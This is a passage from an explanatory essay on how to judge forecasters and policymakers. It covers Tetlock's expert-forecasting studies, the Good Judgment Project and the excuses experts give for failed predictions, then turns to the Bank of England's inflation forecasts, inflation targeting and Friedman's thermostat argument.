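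Another economist, John Cochrane, argued that hedgehogs are better at conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a government adopts a given policy. That would matter a lot to a minister, who needs to know what a tax cut would do more than whether Parliament will pass one. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock replied that the idea is worth testing, but that doing so is very hard. Governments rarely adopt a policy exactly as the forecaster imagined it, so a forecaster who is wrong can always say that the conditions were not met. They also doubted that hedgehogs would do better, because experts become less accurate as they judge more complicated combinations of events.

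They found more merit in a different defence. Hedgehogs make bold predictions, so when something astonishing happens, one of them has usually predicted it, but they also predict many astonishing things that never happen. Whether the occasional success is worth the false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A finance minister might tolerate nine false warnings of a banking collapse to get one true one, but would be foolish to act on predictions of a boom that were wrong as often.

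### Forecasting tournaments for US intelligence

Tetlock's first study showed which experts forecast better, but it didn't test whether anyone's forecasting could be improved. He got the chance to test this when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the tournament, in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world politics. Most questions concerned events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. The organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. They used Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared gaps between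 forecast and outcome for every possible answer, so scores run from 0 to 2 and always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers and tried three ways of improving their forecasts.

After each year, the project took the 2% of its forecasters with the best scores, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, and put them together in teams. Infoproc (2015) quotes a review that describes many of them as mathematicians, scientists or software engineers, though they also included a pharmacist, a Pilates instructor and an underwater-hockey coach. They were above average in intelligence but seldom geniuses.

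It also gave people about an hour of training, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, to extend existing trends, and to watch for overconfidence and for evidence that merely confirmed what they already thought. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner write that the training improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a whole year.

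Finally, the project assigned some forecasters to teams and others to work alone. Tetlock and Gardner report that the teams were 23% more accurate in the first year. Team members could share information and question each other's reasoning, which people can't do when their separate guesses are simply averaged.

Individual forecasters' skill lasted from year to year. According to Tetlock and Gardner, the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status each year. If scores vary equally widely in both years, a forecaster who is one standard deviation better than average this year will probably be about 0.65 standard deviations better next year. So a judge should shrink a year's forecasting record toward the average by about a third, compared with more than 60% for President X's lead after eight years of growth.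 The forecasting record needs less shrinking because it covers many separate questions a year, while a ruler's record has only one growth figure a year.

The tournament's questions were about events much nearer in the future than most of those in Tetlock's earlier study, which probably made them easier to predict. The figures on training and teams come from the people who ran the winning project, although IARPA set the questions and scored the forecasts.

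It is less clear that individual superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts, though many accounts claim they did. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* at first credited superforecasters with beating the analysts, but later credited the project's best method of combining forecasts instead. According to the same article, one team in a different tournament did four times better on a relative Brier score than a team of official "top forecasters". Some of the success in the IARPA tournament was therefore due to the mathematics of combining forecasts.

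Combining forecasts mathematically can make a group more certain than any of its members. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Tetlock imagined several advisers who each tell the president that something has a 70% chance. If they all read the same report, the answer is 70%. But if one relied on satellites, another on spies and a third on broken codes, the true chance should be higher. Suppose the event had a 50% chance before anyone saw the evidence, and the three pieces of evidence are independent. Each adviser's odds are 7 to 3, and multiplying the three together gives 343 to 27, or about 93%.

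The president should also ask her advisers for numerical probabilities. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded numerical forecasts to match phrases like those intelligence analysts use. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss did not depend on extreme probabilities, short horizons or one particular scoring rule. An adviser who says only that a coup is "likely" leaves out some of what she knows. Her record also can't be scored, because she can later claim she meant 55% or 95%.

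### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Many government decisions, such as those on pensions and nuclear treaties, take decades to show results. Tetlock had asked a few of his experts about events that far ahead, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score the answers. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 forecast whether particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether particular borders would change or regions secede. Tetlock and his colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance.

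Specialists on nuclear weapons did well. They had given an average probability of 72% to countries that openly became nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to those that did not. Specialists on borders did no better than anyone else.

| Forecasts 25 years ahead | Average probability when the change happened | Average probability when it did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 72% | 9% | 0.05 |
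| Nuclear weapons, others | 52% | 13% | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, always stating the true frequency | 12% | 12% | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 37% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 41% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Borders, always stating the true frequency | 23% | 23% | 0.17 |

The forecasters beat the rule in the third and sixth rows, even though it used frequencies that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Nuclear specialists' warnings were also more reliable. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of openly becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to openly become nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

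These results depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead overlap, so the statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the samples were small and that they biased the results by asking easy questions about a calm period. They also asked for quick answers, about one country a minute, on a scale that forced people to choose between 0% and 10% for unlikely events. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero.

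The forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. If an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years and the yearly risk stays the same, its chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, over ten years and 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, over twenty-five. Most forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods, but not by enough, though nuclear specialists came closest to raising them enough.

A single event could have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score on those forecasts, 0.85 against 0.73. They recommend the logarithmic score for such questions because it penalises a forecaster far more heavily for dismissing a catastrophe that then happens.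 No scoring rule can show whether the yearly risk of nuclear war since 1997 was close to zero, or was 5% and the world was lucky.

### Social scientists and social change

Nuclear specialists had an advantage in their own subject, but a larger and more recent test suggests that people who study society usually lack one. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) reports two tournaments that a group of researchers called the Forecasting Collaborative ran during the COVID-19 pandemic. The questions covered subjects that social scientists study, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, ideological preferences, and racial and gender bias in the United States. Teams received past data on each subject and forecast monthly values for the next year. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. In the second, six months later, 120 teams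 made 546 forecasts, and teams could use new data to revise their earlier ones.

On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple rules, such as predicting the historical average or assuming that last month's value would continue. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public, though a combined forecast is harder to beat than one person's. The pandemic may also have made the year unusually hard to predict. Teams did better if they had published on the subject, included people from several disciplines, used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. This result is more favourable to expertise than that of Tetlock's earlier study, but a minister who wants a forecast of next year's life satisfaction should still ask a statistician to extend the trend before consulting a psychologist.

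## How experts explain away failed predictions

Experts who forecast badly in Tetlock's twenty-year study seldom blamed their theories. He had seen the same thing in the 1980s, when American liberals were sure President Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives were sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Gorbachev's reforms surprised both sides, and Tetlock recalled in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007) that political advisers on the left and right then came up with bizarre justifications for their wrong predictions.

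He calls such arguments belief-system defences, because they let an expert keep a theory after its prediction has failed. One of his examples is an expert who predicted that Canada would break up. The table gives invented examples of how that expert might use each of the main defences.

| Defence | What the expert might say |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | I assumed that the federal government would make no concessions to Quebec. |
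| An outside shock intervened | Nobody could know that a recession would make voters cautious. |
| It almost happened | The separatists got 49.4% of the vote in the 1995 referendum. |
| The timing was off | Quebec will leave, but it will take another generation. |
| Politics is too unpredictable | Nobody can foresee how millions of people will vote. |
| It was the right mistake | It was better to warn people than to let them be caught unprepared. |
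| An unlikely thing happened | I said 90%, and this was the other 10%. |

Any of these could be true, but experts use them selectively, which suggests they are often excuses. Tetlock found that experts blamed bad luck for their failures far more often than they credited good luck for their successes. According to Collins, experts commonly asked for leniency because their own forecast had nearly come true, but almost none asked for the same leniency towards other people. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), which follows experts' reactions as events seemed to confirm or refute their forecasts, reports that most experts tended to cling to their beliefs, especially those who, like hedgehogs, preferred simple theories and firm conclusions.

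Some of this is reasonable, since anyone would look harder for an explanation when a result surprises them. But successes can be lucky too. Many people credit John Maynard Keynes with predicting the Second World War in his 1919 attack on the peace treaty with Germany. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, point out that the war also depended on the rise of the Nazis and on other countries' appeasement of Hitler, neither of which anyone could have foreseen in 1919.

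### How much one failure should count

Suppose an expert is 75% sure of her theory. If it is right, some event is 90% likely, and if a rival theory is right, the event is 50% likely. If the event doesn't happen, she should multiply her odds of 3 to 1 by 10%/50%, which gives 0.6 to 1, so she should now be about 38% sure. If she had started out 95% sure, perhaps because the theory had passed many earlier tests, she should still be 79% sure. One miss should make her less confident, but it isn't enough reason to drop a well-supported theory.

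In Tetlock's study, a typical fox made about 59% of the adjustment this calculation calls for, and a typical hedgehog made 19%. If both started out 75% sure, the fox would drop to about 53% and the hedgehog only to 68%. The calculation also requires the expert to ask how likely the event would be if she were wrong. Collins says few experts did this without prompting, and that they nearly always worked out the odds as if their own view of the world were correct.

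Many of the experts also misremembered their forecasts, recalling a higher probability for what happened than they had given, though foxes did this less. If the expert in the example remembers her 90% forecast as 60%, she will think she should still be 71% sure of her theory. One hedgehog suggested to Tetlock that misremembering might be useful because it unclutters the mind. But it also hides reasons to reconsider, so a judge should work from the written forecast.

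### Unmet conditions and outside shocks

Economists who expected rapid market reform to revive Russia's economy in the 1990s could say, when the economy shrank, that the government never fully carried out the reform. They may well be right. Readers can judge this explanation by asking whether the economists said beforehand what would count as full reform, and whether they would have called the reform incomplete if the economy had boomed.

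An expert who names an exception beforehand has to make a less confident forecast. Suppose the expert in the earlier example says there is a 30% chance that the conditions for her theory won't hold, in which case the event is only 50% likely. Her forecast falls from 90% to 78% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%), and a miss should then reduce her confidence in the theory from 75% to 57%, not 38%. An expert who thinks of the exception afterwards limits the loss of confidence in her theory by the same amount, without having made the weaker forecast.

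Poast argues in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023) that the big questions in world politics come with many conditions attached. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of how lighter sanctions or a military ultimatum would change the odds that Iran openly goes nuclear. A government can adopt only one of these policies, so the forecast about the other is never tested. In fairness, the untested forecast should be void, like a bet on a cancelled match, and the expert should get neither blame nor credit for it.

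Sometimes a forecast changes what happens. If an intelligence agency warns of an attack and the police prevent it, the warning will look like a false alarm. Anyone judging the agency should look for evidence of what the police did because of the warning, such as arrests or seized weapons.

When an expert blames an outside shock, the judge has to ask whether a careful forecaster would have allowed for it. In *Social Psychologist Dr. Philip Tetlock on the Predictive Errors of Political Experts* (Van Nuys, 2005), Tetlock discusses the American welfare reform of 1996. Many liberals predicted starvation in the streets, while many conservatives predicted that a revived work ethic would transform inner cities. Almost ten years later, neither had happened. A liberal might blame the failed prediction on the boom of the late 1990s, which created jobs for people who lost their benefits. But the economy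 had been growing since 1991, so the boom was hardly a surprise. An engineer has a better excuse if a house slides down a hill because of an earthquake on an undiscovered fault.

Shocks of some sort are common. If wars, banking crises and epidemics upset one forecast in five, an expert shouldn't be 95% sure of any forecast that a shock could upset, even if she can't say which shock will come.

### Near misses and late arrivals

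After the invasion of Iraq went badly, some experts who had supported it said that it had almost gone their way. A near miss is evidence about an expert's judgment. When Quebec's separatists narrowly lost the 1995 independence referendum, the result showed that an expert who had expected a narrow loss understood the province better than one who had expected a landslide against them. But a vote that close is a reason to have put their chances at about 50%, so it does little to excuse an expert who gave them a 90% chance of winning.

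People can also easily choose a near miss that suits their argument. Tetlock and colleagues' nuclear specialists gave Iran, on average, a 52% chance of openly becoming a nuclear power within 25 years, while the other forecasters gave it 46%. Iran had not done so by 2022, so the specialists' average forecast did worse, with a Brier score of 0.27 against 0.21. If we count Iran as a nuclear power because it came close, the specialists do better, scoring 0.23 against 0.29. But an Iranian bomb might have led Saudi Arabia and Egypt to build their own. The specialists had given Saudi Arabia a 6% chance and Egypt 4%, while the others had given them 14% and 8%. If all three countries had gone nuclear, the specialists would have done worse again, with an average score across the three of 0.68 against 0.63.

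Tetlock and colleagues admit that no one knows how close Iran came. A judge should therefore score forecasts against what happened, and if she makes allowances for near misses, she should do so for every forecaster.

Experts who say they were wrong only about the timing can turn out to be right without this being much evidence for their theory. In 1999 two American writers claimed that the Dow Jones share index, then a little above 10,000, would reach 36,000 within a few years. Tetlock joked in 2005 that it would get there eventually, and it did, in November 2021. But growth of less than 6% a year is enough to take an index from 10,500 to 36,000 in 22 years, so its arrival is no evidence for a theory that implied a much faster rise. Similarly, a government with a 3% chance of falling each year has a 78% chance of falling within fifty years, so anyone who keeps predicting its fall will probably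 be right in the end. Tetlock's example was the Castro regime in Cuba, whose fall experts had long predicted.

He also warned against dismissing this defence, since some predictions do come true late. Some things may even be easier to predict in the long run. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, commenting on Tetlock's long-range forecasts, gave the example of how economic development affects democracy. Some hedgehogs likewise argued that Tetlock's questions covered too short a time to show the trends they saw. But as Collins notes, these hedgehogs disagreed about what the trends were, so only a few of them could be right.

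When an expert says a predicted event is merely late, the test is whether she originally gave a deadline and will now give a new one that can also fail. Asking for a probability at 5, 10 and 25 years, as Tetlock did for nuclear weapons, lets an expert who expects slow change say so at the start.

### Bad luck and unpredictable politics

Collins says that experts who thought they were good forecasters at the start of Tetlock's study sounded like radical sceptics about forecasting by the end. The sceptics are partly right about some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues took pairs of cases, where a change happened in one but not the other, and measured how often forecasters had given the change a higher probability in the case where it happened. Guessing would give 50%. On nuclear weapons, the specialists scored 98% for five-year forecasts and 97% for 25-year forecasts. On borders, the score fell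 from 86% for five-year forecasts to 75% for 25-year forecasts.

Politics is more predictable in some areas than in others, and an expert who calls a question unpredictable should show that nobody else did better on it. Many of Tetlock's experts would fail that test, because simple rules that extended recent trends beat them on the same questions. An expert who really has concluded that politics is unpredictable should also withdraw her other forecasts, or at least make them much less confident.

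An expert who says that an unlikely thing simply happened may be right, and a single forecast can't disprove it. The excuse becomes harder to believe as the misses add up over many forecasts. Someone who is 90% sure of each of twenty separate events should expect to be wrong about two of them. If she is calibrated, she has about a 32% chance of being wrong three or more times, but only about a 1% chance of being wrong six or more times. Tetlock's experts were wrong about 30% of the time when they were 90% sure, or six times in twenty.

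### The right mistake

Other experts said that supporting the Iraq war had been the right mistake to make under the circumstances. A minister can be right to close a port before a storm that never arrives, so this can be a good defence of a decision. But it is a poor defence of a forecast, because an expert can recommend caution without exaggerating the danger. If missing a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a government should act whenever the risk is above 10%. An adviser who thinks the risk is 15% can say so and still recommend action.

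Exaggeration also leaves the government unable to tell large risks from small ones. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a government had acted whenever the nuclear specialists put the five-year risk at 30% or more, it would have caught 82% of the cases in which a country openly went nuclear and acted needlessly in only 4% of the others. This rule works only if the specialists give the same probability whatever they want the government to do.

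The test is therefore whether the expert gave her probability separately from her advice. Tetlock also adjusted the scoring to help hedgehogs who said they had made the right mistake or had nearly been right. According to Collins, none of the adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes.

### Forecasts that leave no room for excuses

Many of these arguments would be unnecessary if experts agreed before forecasting on what would count as a failure. Tetlock said in his 2007 talk that the most accurate experts on the Iraq war had been regional specialists who opposed the invasion, and that they were now predicting a partition of Iraq into Kurdish, Shia and Sunni areas. Iraq is still one state, but its Kurdish region governs itself and voted for independence in 2017. Nobody can say whether the specialists were wrong, nearly right or early, because their prediction, as he reported it,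 had no date and no definition of partition.

They could have asked whether, by the end of 2017, the United Nations would admit a new member state on territory that belonged to Iraq in 2007. An expert could have answered 30% or 5%, and anyone could have scored the answer.

Tetlock tried to write questions whose answers he could check later. He told Van Nuys that for Poland he asked about things like growth, inflation and the size of the armed forces, which he could look up in an encyclopedia, rather than where events were going. Tetlock and colleagues use what they call the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant.

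Tetlock said that experts who turned out to be wrong often blamed the questions. Writing questions that leave no room for dispute is hard. Tetlock and his colleagues asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, with evidence of at least one verifiable test explosion. That leaves out Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons but which has never declared them. Even so, the researchers had to check how their results would change if they scored disputed cases differently. It helps to name a referee beforehand, ideally someone both sides trust, and to let the experts object to a question before they answer it.

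The expert should also write down what would change her mind. For the Iraqi forecast, she might have said that she would halve her estimate if the Kurds had not held an independence referendum by 2012. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate such commitments together, as bets on their reputations, and keep "Lakatosian scorecards" to encourage each other to honour them. The name comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists could reasonably protect a theory from an awkward result by adding an assumption, as long as the amended theory led to new predictions that came true. A judge can apply the same test to any belief-system defence. If the Russian reforms failed only because they were incomplete, for example, countries that carried them out more fully should have done better, which the judge can check.

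Clear questions can be dull. A government wants to know much more about Iraq than whether the United Nations will admit a new member, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between what forecasting specialists offer and what specialists in world politics need. Several narrow questions about the same subject can cover more of it, but someone still has to choose them.

Tetlock suggested to Van Nuys that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal could jointly score pundits' predictions, since neither the left nor the right could easily dismiss the results and pundits would find it hard to refuse. He was not very hopeful, because audiences like confident, exciting forecasts. A government has more power than a television audience to change this, because it can refuse to hire advisers unless they give dates and probabilities and accept an agreed referee.

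## Central banks: an authority with a long published record

Central banks already work on similar terms. A central bank manages a country's money, mainly by setting the interest rate that influences what other banks charge their customers. A higher rate discourages borrowing and spending, which slows price rises after a delay. In many countries the central bank is independent, so ministers can't tell it what rate to set.

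In Britain the government chooses the goal, and the nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee set the interest rate. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (July 2026) gives the goal as 2% inflation over twelve months, with misses above and below counting equally. The committee votes eight times a year and publishes the votes, and every quarter it publishes forecasts for up to three years ahead. The separate Office for National Statistics measures inflation and doesn't revise the figure after its first release. President X's voters had no such target, voting record, forecasts or independent measurement.

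The committee's instructions allow for shocks that will push inflation off target, and for the risk that forcing it straight back would cause undesirable swings. Inflation of 4% can therefore be a failure or a sensible response to a shock, and a judge can't tell which from the target alone.

### Inflation before and after targets

Since 1990 many central banks have adopted inflation targeting, announcing a numerical goal for inflation and setting policy to meet it. New Zealand's inflation averaged 10.2% a year between 1985 and the start of its target in 1990, and 1.9% from then until 2001. But inflation was falling nearly everywhere. In the industrial countries as a group it dropped from over 12% in 1980 to 1.4% in 2002, according to the US Federal Reserve (2003).

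Ball and Sheridan (2004), in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. The table shows average yearly inflation from 1985 until targeting began, and from then until about 2001. For the countries without targets, they used the average date on which the other seven began targeting.

| | Before | After | Fall |
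|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries with targets | 5.84% | 1.88% | 3.96 points |
| Thirteen countries without | 3.72% | 1.95% | 1.77 points |
| New Zealand (target) | 10.23% | 1.94% | 8.29 points |
| Portugal (no target) | 10.64% | 3.54% | 7.10 points |

Inflation fell by 2.19 percentage points more in the countries with targets, and the difference was statistically significant. But those countries started with higher inflation, which is probably why they wanted a new policy. Like Connecticut after its record year of traffic deaths, they were likely to improve whatever they did. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

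To allow for this, Ball and Sheridan added each country's starting inflation to the comparison and estimated

*change in inflation = 1.12 − 0.78 × starting inflation − 0.55 (only if the country had a target)*

A country that started with 6% inflation could expect to end at about 2.4% without a target and 1.9% with one. After accounting for starting inflation, the benefit of targeting shrank from 2.19 percentage points to 0.55, which was no longer statistically significant. Starting inflation alone explained most of the differences between countries.

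The Cambridge economist Geraats replied that such tests have too little power to tell a real effect from regression to the mean, and illustrated this with simulations. The estimate's margin of error supports her. With only twenty countries, it runs from a reduction of about 1.3 points, which would be a considerable success if it lasted, to an increase of about 0.2. Ball and Sheridan's dating may also hide some of the benefit. Sweden announced its target in 1993, but they start from 1995, the first year the target applied to, so they count any effect of the announcement in the "before" period.

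Eight of the thirteen countries without targets, including Portugal, were preparing to join the euro, which required them to bring inflation down. Ball and Sheridan's result therefore suggests that a target did little better than other ways of committing to low inflation. It doesn't show that inflation would have fallen if central banks had done nothing. More recently, *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting* largely supports Ball and Sheridan, concluding that targeting has received more credit for low inflation than the evidence supports.

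### Forecasting the inflation of 2021 to 2023

Central banks' forecasts should be easier to score than their results, and from 2021 the forecasts went badly wrong. British inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compares the Bank's accuracy with that of other central banks. It uses the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss, which weights large misses heavily, as the Brier score does. The table shows this error for inflation forecasts made one year ahead, in percentage points.

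| Forecaster | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Outside forecasters of British inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Riksbank (Sweden) | 0.38 | 5.01 |

Accuracy in the calm years before the pandemic did not predict accuracy afterward. The Riksbank went from the most accurate of the six central banks to the least accurate, while Norges Bank went from last to second. The rank correlation between the two periods is about −0.26. Six banks are too few to show that skill in calm years is useless later, but there is no sign in the table that it carried over. Some of the later ranking is probably also luck, since the rise in gas prices hit some economies much harder than others.

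The outside forecasters' figure is the average forecast of a large panel, which individual forecasters have seldom beaten. Its errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank of England's. Bernanke concluded that global shocks caused most of the misses, and that any faults in method were common to central banks. This means the Bank was not unusually bad at forecasting, but it is a weaker defence than it sounds. Outside forecasters read the Bank's forecasts and use similar models, so they could easily share its mistakes.

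Bernanke was much harsher about how the Bank made its forecasts. Some of its software was out of date, its main economic model had significant shortcomings, and staff spent so much time producing the next forecast that they neglected these tools. They also tended to make small adjustments to the previous forecast, so they could be slow to notice that the economy had changed. He recommended that staff regularly identify and explain large errors.

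The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is partly a response to that advice. It compares the Bank's forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with those of outside forecasters and three kinds of model, and finds that no rival was consistently better. For inflation a year ahead, a simple model that extends past inflation had errors about 20% larger than the Bank's, though the model did just as well two or three years ahead. The Bank did worse on unemployment, which it overpredicted on average at every horizon, and a simple model's unemployment errors were 20% smaller a year ahead. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), an academic evaluation, also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks.

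The Bank's staff also tried to explain their largest miss. In August 2021 they forecast inflation of about 2.6% for the end of 2022, and it came in 8.2 percentage points higher. When they reran the forecast with actual energy prices, the error shrank by about 4 points. Rising world prices for other goods accounted for about 3 more, though 2 of those depend on the staff's judgment that these prices affected Britain more than usual.

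The forecasts are also conditional on certain assumptions. The Bank assumes that its own interest rate will follow the path that financial markets expect, even if the committee has other plans. In August 2021 markets expected a rise of 0.45 points, and the committee eventually raised the rate by 5.15. Since higher rates reduce inflation, the inflation forecast would have missed by even more if the rate had followed the assumed path. The Bank also counts only policies that the government has announced. Its February 2021 forecast therefore left out an extension of the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home in the pandemic, although almost everyone expected one. Unemployment came in lower than forecast, but that error mostly reflects the convention rather than the Bank's judgement.

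The Bank of England's two-year-ahead inflation forecasts made since August 2021 were too low by nearly 2 percentage points on average, and its assumptions about energy and interest rates explain little of that error. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, accept that unpredictable shocks caused some of the failure but also blame slow reactions. They show that the Bank's forecasts for the very near future kept missing in the same direction by growing amounts, and that a forecaster could have used those misses to infer that the trend had broken. This criticism is fairer than complaining that nobody foresaw the invasion of Ukraine, because the Bank had the evidence at the time.

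### The committee against its own economists

Policymakers can change what their staff tell them, so a judge can test whether the changes help. At the Federal Reserve, economists prepare a forecast, and the members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, see it before they make their own. The economists Christina and David Romer asked in 2008 which combination of the two best predicted what happened:

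*outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × committee forecast*

If the committee's members knew something useful that the staff had missed, *c* would be positive. For inflation and unemployment, *c* was close to zero and *b* was close to one, so someone who had both forecasts should have ignored the committee's.

This means the changes made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. If the staff's typical error is 1 point and the committee moves the forecast by half a point in a direction unrelated to the truth, the typical error rises to √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12 points. The committee's members were experienced and well informed, but so were the staff, who had presumably already used most of what the members knew.

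The result hasn't held up in later years. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers had more recently improved on the staff's forecasts, especially when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. In Britain, too, staff judgment made the Bank of England's forecasts of current growth far more accurate than its models during the pandemic, when the government ordered factories and shops to close. Over the decade, the models' errors were about three times as large as those of the Bank's forecasts. The Bank also says that the committee's own judgments about how long inflation would last reduced its errors after 2021. People seem to add most when events have no close precedent in the data, which may be why Tetlock's experts, who mostly forecast ordinary politics, did worse than simple rules.

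Neither result is strong evidence about individuals, because the committee's published forecast combines many members' views. One good forecaster could be hidden among several bad ones.

### Friedman's thermostat

Even perfect forecasts and perfect decisions would leave a judge with a puzzle. Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, described American inflation before the mid-1980s as the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate. Afterwards the room seemed to have a reasonably good one. Milton Friedman, who had been one of the Federal Reserve's severest critics, explained the change with an equation:

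*M × V = P × y*

*M* is the amount of money, *V* is its velocity (how often each dollar changes hands in a year), *P* is the price level and *y* is output. To keep *P* steady, the central bank has to adjust *M* whenever *V* or *y* moves. Between 1988 and 1997 velocity rose sharply, and the Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year. Velocity then fell back, and money growth rose to 7.5%. Inflation stayed low throughout.

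Friedman believed that money affects prices, and that inflation was steady because the Federal Reserve had changed the money supply by about the right amount. Someone who compared only money growth with inflation would see money growth more than double while inflation barely moved, and might conclude that money has no effect on prices. Economists call the general argument Friedman's thermostat. In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler burns more gas on cold days and the rooms stay at 20 degrees, so the gas bill bears no relation to the indoor temperature. Someone who didn't know what a boiler does could infer that it heats nothing.

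The same thing happens with interest rates. In the next table, each point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point, and the pressure on prices grows every year. One bank offsets all of this pressure, and the other offsets 80%.

| Inflation if the bank did nothing | Perfect bank's rate rise | Its inflation | Timid bank's rate rise | Its inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 2% | 0 | 2.0% |
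| 3% | 2 points | 2% | 1.6 points | 2.2% |
| 4% | 4 points | 2% | 3.2 points | 2.4% |
| 5% | 6 points | 2% | 4.8 points | 2.6% |

The perfect bank's rate rises have no visible link to inflation. The timid bank's inflation is highest when its interest rate is highest, so a judge working only from its record would conclude that raising rates causes inflation, when in fact it lowers inflation.

This makes outcome scores unreliable. A bank that did nothing in a country without shocks would have the same record as a perfect bank, so steady inflation doesn't show that a bank was skilful. Comparing countries doesn't help much if their central banks all offset shocks well, because they will all produce inflation of about 2%, whatever method each uses. This is another way to read Ball and Sheridan's result. When a good bank misses its target, it is because of something it couldn't have foreseen, so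 ranking good banks by their misses ranks them by luck.

A judge can still ask whether the misses were predictable. A good controller uses everything it knows, so its errors should follow no pattern that it could have spotted beforehand. The run of errors in one direction that Castle and colleagues describe is therefore better evidence against the Bank of England than the much larger 8.2-point miss. But predictable misses may not be mistakes, because a committee may deliberately bring inflation down slowly to protect jobs. Its critics would then be disputing its priorities, and no one can settle that dispute from the figures.

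### One governor, one decision

From a published record this good, a judge can say a fair amount about the institution but much less about a governor. The Bank of England forecast inflation about as well as anyone else, corrected itself too slowly after 2021, and published enough for outsiders to find this out.

Friedman admired Alan Greenspan, who became the Federal Reserve's chairman in 1987, but did not credit him with bringing inflation under control, because it came under control at about the same time in New Zealand, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Australia, under other people. He gave most of the credit to a change in economic theory, which had persuaded central banks to make stable prices their main goal. His chart measured only inflation, so it could not have shown the loose regulation of banks for which critics blamed Greenspan after the financial crisis of 2008.

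A Bank of England governor serves a single term of eight years. Suppose a poor governor lets inflation run half a point above target on average, and chance moves inflation by a typical 0.6 points a year, the size of the Bank's errors in 2015–19. Averaging over *n* years cuts the effect of chance to 0.6/√*n*, so it would take about six years for the half point to be clearly distinguishable, at twice the typical effect of chance. With the 3.7-point errors of 2022–25, it would take more than 200 years. Both would take longer in practice, because high inflation in one year tends to continue into the next. A poor governor could therefore be identified within one term only if the term were calm, which is when the job is easiest.

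The governor is also only one of nine voters. In February 2026 the committee voted five to four to hold the interest rate at 3.75%, and the minority wanted 3.5% (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Report*, February 2026). Any one of the five could have changed the decision. But if a full point on the interest rate moves inflation by half a point, as in the table, a quarter of a point moves it by about 0.13, far less than the usual error even in calm years. Inflation could end up at 1.5% or 3%, and it would still be unclear which side was right.

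To judge a single decision, a judge has to read the members' arguments and check them against what the members knew. Bernanke recommended in his review that the committee regularly compare forecasts for different interest-rate paths and publish some of them. If the committee did so, a judge could see what each side thought a quarter of a point would do, although she could check the results only for the path the committee chose.

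## Whether good forecasts or good advice show fitness to govern

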